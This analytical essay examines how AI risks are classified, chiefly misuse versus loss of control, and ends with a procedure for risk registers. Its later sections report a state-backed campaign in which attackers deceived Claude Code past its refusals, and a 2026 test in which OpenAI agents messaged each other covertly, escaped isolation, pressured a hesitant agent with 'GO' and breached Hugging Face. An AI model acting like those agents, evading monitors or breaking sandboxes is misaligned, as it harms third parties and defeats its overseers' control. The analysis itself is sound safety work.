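Most writing about the order of AI's dangers uses the terms "near-term" and "long-term". *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) describes a dispute between "presentists", who call for attention to near-term AI, and "futurists", who call for attention to long-term AI. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that people often mistakenly see the two sets of issues as entirely disconnected.

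The terms "near-term" and "long-term" don't match the split between misuse and loss of control. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) collected examples of each from other papers. The near-term examples include data privacy and autonomous weapons, but also accidents with self-driving cars, in which a system does something nobody wanted. The long-term examples include power relations as well as superintelligence.

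Prunkl and Whittlestone found that people use the words for four separate differences:

- Capabilities: whether the problem comes from current AI or from much more advanced systems.
- Impacts: whether society feels the effects soon or far in the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand the problem fairly well or are speculating.
- Extremity: whether problems of every size count or mainly the largest.

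All four are matters of degree, and a problem can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, a current algorithm that treats some groups unfairly might cause inequality that lasts for generations.

The 2014 sentence changes several of these at once. It compares familiar ownership problems with an extreme and speculative control problem, which makes control seem to come later. The order is much less clear for problems of similar size. Limited problems of both kinds already exist: governments use AI for surveillance, and trading programs caused the 2010 flash crash, which none of their owners wanted. The extreme versions, such as a coup carried out with obedient machines or a system that nobody can ever stop, are still in the future, if they happen at all.

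Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, criticise both labels for similar reasons. They expect bias and inequality to remain problems for the foreseeable future, and they write that the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want may cause significant harm within a decade, if it hasn't already.

Serious misuse may come before serious loss of control if it requires less capability. That is plausible for fraud, because a program that only follows instructions can help a criminal but cannot escape. But the coup that Davidson and colleagues describe requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in strategy and hacking, and a system with those skills would probably also be very hard to contain.

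### Catastrophe by accumulation

An existential catastrophe could also begin with harms people call near-term. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two paths. On the decisive path, a misaligned superintelligence causes a sudden disaster. The damage spreads quickly because so much of the world's infrastructure is connected to the system, and each resource it gains helps it take more. On the accumulative path, many smaller disruptions from different AI systems gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

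Her example of the accumulative path is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into people's household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public so distrustful that governments struggle to restore order or work with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

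Unlike gradual disempowerment, this path ends in a sudden collapse. It also conflicts with the supposed order, because owners' decisions about surveillance, automation and propaganda help cause the final catastrophe, and no single system has to escape human control. Kasirzadeh does not specify who launches the cyberattack, but if people do, the last step is also misuse.

One objection is that earlier civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

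She also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative path is less plausible than the decisive one. This is a modest claim, since neither has happened. She acknowledges that researchers still need methods for calculating how smaller risks combine. Her argument shows that an early problem can be part of a late catastrophe, but not how likely that is.

### How early decisions limit later control

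Even if systems that are very hard to control arrive only later, today's owners can affect how hard those systems will be to control. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh write that current research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. Bristow and colleagues think both sides of the dispute share this worry, because both seem to assume that design flaws built into AI today will be harder to reverse later.

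One such decision is which kind of AI to develop. If companies spend most of their money on one kind, engineers' skills, software and computer chips all adapt to it. Researchers may later find another kind that is easier to inspect and correct, but it would start years behind, and a company racing its competitors could hardly switch without losing ground.

Owners also decide what to connect their systems to. Kasirzadeh's decisive path assumes that the superintelligence is extensively connected to the world's infrastructure, and people would have made many of those connections earlier for ordinary commercial reasons. Keeping power stations and factories disconnected from AI systems might slow a disaster down, although a system good at hacking could make its own connections.

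A third decision is how much authority to hand over. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system balance supply and demand on its grid. In the first year, 40 engineers can take over within minutes if anyone switches the system off. The company then closes the control room to save money and adds thousands of small generators that only software can coordinate. Ten years later, the off switch still works, but using it would black out a city. The AI is no more capable or less obedient than before, but the company has made it much harder to stop.

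David Collingridge described the general difficulty in 1980. People can easily change a new technology but cannot predict its effects, and by the time they know the effects, the technology is hard to change. The electricity company might have kept its control room if it had known in the first year what would happen by the tenth.

### Should people work on ownership first?

Some organisations give priority to present problems because they are urgent. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises the attention given to superintelligence when existing models already urgently need governing. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but does not want AGI to be the only focus.

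Others doubt that early work on advanced AI is useful. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He asked how people could work productively on that problem when they have never set foot on the planet.

The problem that will arrive first is not necessarily the one to work on first, because some problems take longer to solve. If an ownership problem will arrive in three years and a law to deal with it takes one year to pass, legislators can wait two years. But if a control problem will arrive in ten years and the necessary research takes twelve, researchers should have started two years ago.

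Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a dispute over this point. Oren Etzioni argued against the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the best-known proponent of the idea, had never assumed superhuman AI would arrive soon.

Ng's objection is harder to answer, because researchers who know little about a future system could spend 12 years on the wrong problem. But the objection has become weaker since he made it in 2015, because researchers can now study real systems that break their developers' rules, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

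The choice also depends on values. Someone who thinks society should help the worst off first may work on discrimination by current systems whatever they believe about superintelligence, while someone who gives equal weight to future generations may choose differently on the same evidence.

The advice to work on ownership first also assumes that the two kinds of work compete. The same idea was common in criticism of the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Critics said the letter gave speculative risks too much attention at the expense of harm the industry was already causing. Bristow and colleagues note that people dispute whether concern about one set of problems takes resources from the other, and recommend testing such claims empirically. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term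 AI risks*, worry that people will struggle to manage the risks properly without a more productive discussion.

### If every owner would fail

Ownership could still stop mattering at some level of capability. If nobody can control a superhuman system, a careful owner will fail just as a reckless one will.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, notes that nobody has formally established that people can control AGI or superintelligence. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to build such systems, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. He also quotes the view that the problem is more likely solvable than not, but that nobody will get around to solving it in time.

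Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that it "doesn't matter" whether the good guys or the bad guys build superintelligence, because engineers understand so little about AI. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI researchers with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. The operators had a well-understood machine and careful safety manuals, which they neglected. A more conscientious operator might have prevented the disaster by following the manuals. AI researchers have no such manual, and being conscientious is much less useful when nobody knows what the manual should say.

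They do not think the problem is unsolvable, however. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains that they think people could eventually learn to align superintelligence through trial and error, the way they learned to fly. But the first serious mistake might leave no chance to try again. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, the book's warning applies to any group that uses "anything remotely like current techniques". Their claim that every owner would fail is therefore about methods like today's, and might stop being true after enough research.

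At the opposite extreme, control is so easy that every owner gets an obedient system. The outcome then depends entirely on what the owner wants, and ownership matters more as systems become more capable. At either extreme, owners can't affect the chance of losing control of a system once they build it, so both support causal independence. But only the first supports the idea that ownership eventually stops mattering.

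### When racing changes the outcome

Invented figures can illustrate what happens between these extremes. Suppose racing cuts the safety work that owners do before deployment from four years to two.

| Safety work needed for control | Without a race (four years) | With a race (two years) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | System stays under control | System stays under control |
| Three years | System stays under control | Owner loses control |
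| Twenty years | Owner loses control | Owner loses control |

Racing makes a difference only if the necessary work takes more than two years and no more than four. Nobody knows how long it would take, but an analyst might estimate a 50% chance that two years are enough, a 30% chance that it takes between two and four, and a 20% chance that it takes longer. Racing would then raise the chance of losing control from 20% to 50%. A pessimist who puts the same three chances at 1%, 2% and 97% would conclude that racing raises the risk only from 97% to 99%.

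The two analysts agree about how much safety work a race eliminates, but their disagreement about how hard control is alone makes the effect of racing 15 times as large for one as for the other. Armstrong and colleagues' racing model leaves out the pessimist's case, because every team in it can choose complete safety.

The table is also too simple, because it leaves out any benefit from unfinished safety work. If each year of work reduced the risk a little, racing would do some harm in all three rows.

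### How hard do experts think control is?

Expert opinion varies widely. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have "almost no chance of success". According to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Amodei called himself "relatively an optimist" in 2025 but put the chance of things going "really really badly" at 25%. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions it leaves open: how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

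Bristow and colleagues describe another group, mostly concerned with social harms, who think uncontrollable AI is extremely unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. They may think this because they doubt that anyone is about to build superintelligence, not because they think it would be easy to control.

An overall probability such as Amodei's is hard to use here, partly because it includes dangers other than losing control. Even if a risk register gave a separate figure for loss of control, that figure would not show whether racing matters. Suppose a race leaves two years for safety work, and ending it would leave four. Two experts both put the chance of losing control in a race at 25%, because both think there is a 75% chance that two years are enough. The first thinks that in the remaining 25% of cases even four years would be too few, so ending the race would not help. The second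 is sure that four years would be enough, so ending the race would remove the danger.

Amodei later claimed that control depends on how careful developers are, which implies that some owners could keep control where others fail. Altman and Brockman come closer to the view that every owner would fail, since they warned that even perfect alignment might not preserve control.

### Owners still decide whether to build

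Even if every owner would fail to control a superintelligence, someone has to build it first. The overall chance of losing control is the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the chance that control then fails. Suppose control would fail 99% of the time, whoever the owner is. A cautious government with a 10% chance of building superintelligence in the next 20 years creates a risk of about 10%, and a reckless one with an 80% chance creates a risk of about 79%. The owner's identity therefore makes a large difference to the overall risk, even though it doesn't change the chance of failure once the system exists.

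Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this themselves when they call for an international ban. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that leaders who understood the danger would not build superintelligence, because they don't want to die either. They admit that a reckless state might try if it expected a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. So whether anyone builds it depends on what owners believe and how much risk they will accept.

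Tan's model partly supports them. In the earlier example, the AI was worth 60 and cost 10 to deploy. With a 95% chance of success, going first is worth 57 before costs, so it is attractive. With a 1% chance, it is worth only 0.6, so nobody would want to go first. But a leader might think his own system has a 5% chance and his rival's only 1%. If he put the harm from a disaster at 1,000, that four-point difference would add 40 to the value of going first, and he would rather deploy than let his rival do it. A ban is therefore easier to agree on if leaders distrust their own engineers as much as their rivals'.

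Owners also influence when anyone builds the system. In the table, the case where the work needed 20 years looked hopeless only because the alternative to racing was a four-year wait. If states agreed to wait 25 years and used the time for research, the system in that row would end up under control. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the world has avoided a large-scale nuclear war for more than 80 years since the invention of the atomic bomb, and they think a similar delay might well be enough for superintelligence. They want strict monitoring and would accept military force against a state that insisted on building it. By comparison, the companies' pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks.

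A defender of the split can answer that no particular owner matters if many could build such a system. Suppose ten companies and states each have an independent 20% chance of building one. The chance that at least one does is 89%, and replacing one of them with an owner who would never build it lowers the overall chance only to 87%. A treaty that reduced each owner's chance to 2% would lower the overall chance to 18%.

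## Checking whether the remedies separate, and choosing a classification

Someone can accept that ownership affects control and that both problems already exist, and still give each risk its own team and budget. This makes sense if measures against criminals do nothing about misbehaving systems, and vice versa.

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk he calls a provocation, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment because AI systems are changing from tools into agents. Someone who misuses a tool carries out most of the harmful plan themselves, while someone who misuses an agent mainly tells it what to do, and the agent does the rest. An agent that adopted the same goal without any instruction would take much the same steps, so the two cases differ only in what Ngo calls "the very first bit", which is whether a person gave the instruction.

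If misuse and loss of control involve the same steps, the same tools should catch them. Ngo, drawing on his research at OpenAI, pairs problems that people usually treat separately.

| Against misalignment | Against misuse | What both require |
|---|---|---|
| Watching what an AI system does | Watching what users ask it to do | Records of activity and a way to review them |
| Finding a system that behaves well until it switches to a different aim | Finding a backdoor, a change in behaviour that somebody planted | Finding the inputs that trigger the change |
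| Stopping AI systems from passing each other hidden messages | Stopping jailbreaks | Preventing an input from making a system do harm |

Some of these pairs match better than others. A company can review users and agents with the same records, but it also has information about users that has no counterpart for agents, such as who pays for an account and whether the same person has opened ten more.

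The comparison with backdoors is less exact. Whoever plants a backdoor knows what triggers it and may leave traces in the training data or the company's access logs. No one plants a spontaneous change, and its trigger may be as vague as a sign that testing is over. A search for a secret phrase could therefore find the backdoor but miss the spontaneous change, while realistic behavioural tests might reveal either.

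### Does it matter who leads?

Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to gain power illegitimately. Terrorists with an AI assistant could form one, and so could a company that breaks the law with the help of its AI systems. Ngo thinks it seldom matters for technical or political work whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge, which might not even be known.

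His definition handles some cases that are hard to classify under the split, such as the dictator whose AI systems may or may not still obey him. The authorities could act against such a group before they knew who was leading it.

Ngo thinks the type of group matters much more. He thinks states probably build most of the worst biological weapons, and they will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes a model, so publication might mainly help defenders. People often discuss these weapons as something terrorists might build with a published model, which is a reason not to publish it. Similarly, a misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that runs throughout a major army.

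But ignoring who leads a coalition hides information that people need in order to respond to it.

**Liability.** A court can ask what a person intended if that person leads the coalition, but if an AI system leads, the court has to ask what the developer, the operator and any human helpers knew, and decide how culpable each of them was. A prosecutor cannot charge any of them knowing only that they belonged to a misaligned coalition.

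**Deterrence.** The threat of prison deters people who fear prison and expect to be sent there if they offend. Nobody can imprison an AI system, and a system that responded to the threat of deletion might hide its behaviour better. The law can still deter people from helping an AI system, which weakens any coalition that needs their help.

Arresting a person stops the AI systems working with him if they wait for his instructions, but otherwise it only removes a helper. Deleting the AI systems is less effective when a person is in charge, because he can get others.

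Ngo's term is therefore more useful for noticing and interrupting an attack than for deciding what to do afterwards. It also leaves out harms in which nobody seeks power illegitimately, such as gradual disempowerment through lawful business decisions.

### An intrusion that people directed

Two intrusions show how far the similarity goes. AI agents did most of the work in both, but people ordered only one of them.

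Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

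People chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, because its training would otherwise have led it to refuse. Anthropic estimates that AI then did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. The percentage doesn't account for the importance of each task, such as deciding whom to attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and reporting public information as secret.

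### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. In its first disclosure of what happened, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so it could measure the models' full abilities. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. Many of the agents were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Some agents looked for solutions elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

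Most of them already had the answer the test required. They had found a description of the test online, and their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. This supports Ngo's comparison between jailbreaks and messages among AI systems, because one agent's message had the effect a malicious user's prompt might have had. Other agents saw the same discussions and declined to take part.

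| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The attackers wanted private data | OpenAI wanted to measure abilities, and the agents sought test answers |
| Direction | People chose the targets and made the main decisions | People set the tasks, but agents chose the target and instructed each other |
| Incentives | A state's demand for intelligence, if Anthropic's attribution is right | Training that had rewarded some cheating, and tasks with no safe way to give up |
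| Containment | Anthropic banned accounts over ten days | Hugging Face stopped the activity on its systems, and OpenAI stopped the tests and deactivated the prototype |
| Remedy | Better detection of malicious users, and warnings to victims and authorities | Stronger isolation, monitoring of internal tests, and training agents to stop when a task is impossible |

Hugging Face's response is the best evidence for Ngo's view. The company detected the intruders, stopped them and announced the incident on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own agents. Hugging Face did not need to know whether a person had ordered the intrusion.

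The AI companies' responses support the split. Anthropic could ban accounts, but OpenAI had no malicious customer to ban. Training agents to give up on impossible tasks might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would hardly have slowed spies whose tasks were possible.

OpenAI could still stop its agents, so the attack was not strictly a loss of control. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". Nobody ordered the attack, but that does not settle who was to blame. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. An internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. Whether this was negligence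 or something worse depends on who knew what in those six weeks.

### Which remedies work on both risks?

*Alignment is not all you need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests tackling misuse mostly with existing measures, such as those against bioterrorism, and with better security for critical infrastructure. It treats misalignment as a separate and much harder research problem.

But better security protects a company from any intruder. Fewer flaws in Hugging Face's software would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents, or a criminal, to break in. The post acknowledges an overlap in the other direction, since alignment might help against misuse if the most capable models had safeguards that nobody could remove.

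| Remedy | Reduces misuse | Reduces loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Screening users and banning accounts | Yes | No, unless a user sets the system loose |
| Research on what systems aim at | Little, except where somebody planted the aim | Yes |
| Training agents to stop when a task is impossible | Little | Yes |
| Monitoring what agents do | Yes | Yes |
| Securing the systems that agents might attack | Yes | Yes |
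| Outside audits | Yes | Yes |

The evidence for monitoring comes mainly from safeguards that OpenAI had not applied to its test. OpenAI's protection for customers includes an automatic reviewer. The company later ran it on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a new test, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions.

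OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a favourable test, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. The next incident may look different, and GPT-6.2 Astra already evades such monitoring better in some tests.

When misuse and loss of control have separate budgets, a remedy that reduces both risks can go unfunded. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitoring system costs £10 million a year and prevents £7 million of expected harm from each risk. A team responsible for only one of the risks would reject it as too expensive, even though the company as a whole would come out £4 million ahead by buying it.

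### What an outside audit can find

Illinois SB 315 and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 both provide for outside audits. Audits suit both misuse and loss-of-control risk because one question can uncover a weakness that matters for both. An auditor who visited OpenAI in June 2026 might have asked which of its most capable models ran without monitoring, and the answer would have included the models in its cybersecurity tests. A dishonest employee could have exploited the lack of monitoring as easily as the agents did.

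An audit's scope limits what it can explain. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack, but not the warnings in May or the security response on 5 July. Investigators with this assignment could explain how the agents worked together, but not why the company had missed the early signs.

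According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed a broader approach in which AI companies would systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators, ideally independent, would ask what "motives" lay behind the agents' behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

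Audits for the two risks still require some different records. An auditor looking for misuse needs to see how a company checks its customers, while one looking for misalignment needs to see which behavior the company rewarded in training. A single law can require both kinds of record, but judging them may take more than one specialist.

### Classifications and their purposes

Since some remedies separate and others don't, the split can be kept in some classifications and dropped in others, depending on what each classification is for.

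In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside listed four sources of catastrophic AI risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The list covers how a catastrophe might begin, so an AI race belongs on it. One catastrophe can have several of these sources, for example when a company in a race releases a system that escapes.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, recommends no specific policies. It groups the evidence under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, with no separate category for competition. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, as IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* shows. This classification fits poorly when someone orders a system to resist all interference, because the system is then working as that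 person intended.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives companies a way to show that their most capable models comply with the AI Act. It names four risks for them to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It lists sources of risk, such as a model's capabilities and tendencies, separately. An escaped system that hacks a power grid could count as both offensive hacking and loss of control, but this overlap does little harm if a company has to assess all four risks anyway.

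The MIT AI Risk Repository is more like a catalogue. Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 groups, one of which is "competitive dynamics". People can use it to check their own lists for omissions. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes, the repository also records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises during development or deployment. It therefore records intent and actor separately, whereas the terms "misuse" and "loss of control" combine them.

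*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the repository's 24 groups for a Delphi study, in which experts rate anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts rated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments took no additional precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

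| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. The figures are useful for comparing priorities but shouldn't go straight into a risk register as probabilities.

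### Counting the same disaster twice

The experts' definition of competitive dynamics was a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. An unsafe system then has to do some harm, for instance by helping with a cyberattack, and that harm already has its own row. One expert who rated competition explained that severe scenarios often trace back to companies that cut corners on safety. Another wrote that governance failure, also on the list, causes racing. One imagined disaster can therefore contribute to three or more ratings.

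Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the groups overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. Because they did not assess the risks jointly, they also warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe.

A reader who ignored the warning could misjudge the overall risk badly, because the three ratings are compatible with any chance from 21.5% to about 59% of at least one catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, weapons or competition. The chance would be 21.5% if the catastrophes coincided as often as possible, and about 59%, the sum of the ratings, if they never coincided.

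The same problem affects estimates of what precautions achieve. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts' estimate for competitive dynamics fell by 10 percentage points and their estimate for misalignment fell by 8. If misaligned systems become less likely because competition eases, these reductions partly overlap, and adding them would exaggerate the benefit.

For example, a risk register might list a 5% chance of disaster from misuse, 10% from loss of control and 6% from racing. Suppose all the racing disasters are losses of control that would not have happened without the race. Adding the three lines gives 21%, but this counts the racing disasters twice, and the chance of a disaster is no more than 15%. If a treaty ended the race, that maximum would fall to 9%, but deleting the racing line from the register would leave a total of 15%.

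Leaving competition out gives the right total but hides the reason for the treaty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* avoids both problems by listing race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", meaning something that makes other risks more likely or more severe. In a register, this means giving competition a column instead of a row.

Categories of risk can overlap without harm when nobody adds up the entries in them. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes misuse, loss of control and concentration of power as families of scenarios that are not mutually exclusive. For a reader who wants to imagine what could go wrong, it doesn't matter if a coup with disobedient AI systems appears in all three.

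### A procedure for a risk register

A risk register needs stricter rules because people use it to compare risks and decide where to spend money. It can keep the useful parts of the split by recording intent, system behaviour and incentives separately.

1. **Describe an event.** "An AI agent under test breaks into another company's systems" is an event. "Misuse" and "competition" are not. If two entries describe the same event, merge them.
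2. **Record intent.** Name each person or organisation involved, and write down what they wanted and what they knew. This determines who might be liable and whether a threat of punishment could work.
3. **Record the system's behaviour.** Note whether it would be doing what its user asked and what its owner wanted, and who could correct or stop it. Include how long that would take.
4. **Record incentives.** Write down what would make precautions less likely, such as a deadline, a rival or a reward for cheating. Then apply Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, and ask whether replacing the person in charge would lower the risk much.
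5. **Estimate the effect of each remedy.** Give the event one probability, and write next to each remedy how far it would lower that figure. If monitoring would reduce a yearly chance of 8% to 3%, its effect is 5 percentage points. Don't add up the effects of several remedies, because they may prevent the same event.
6. **Find the shared remedies.** Look for measures that appear under several events, and pay for them from a common budget.

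A misuse team can still handle events in which somebody intends harm, and a control team can handle events in which a system acts against its owner's wishes. When an event fits both descriptions, both teams should work on it, with one person in charge.

People will often have to act before they can complete an entry. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face knew how the intruders had behaved but not whether anyone had sent them. OpenAI could fill in the intent a few days later, when it traced the attack to its own test. On 26 August, it published most of what is known about the incentives, including the training that had rewarded cheating.
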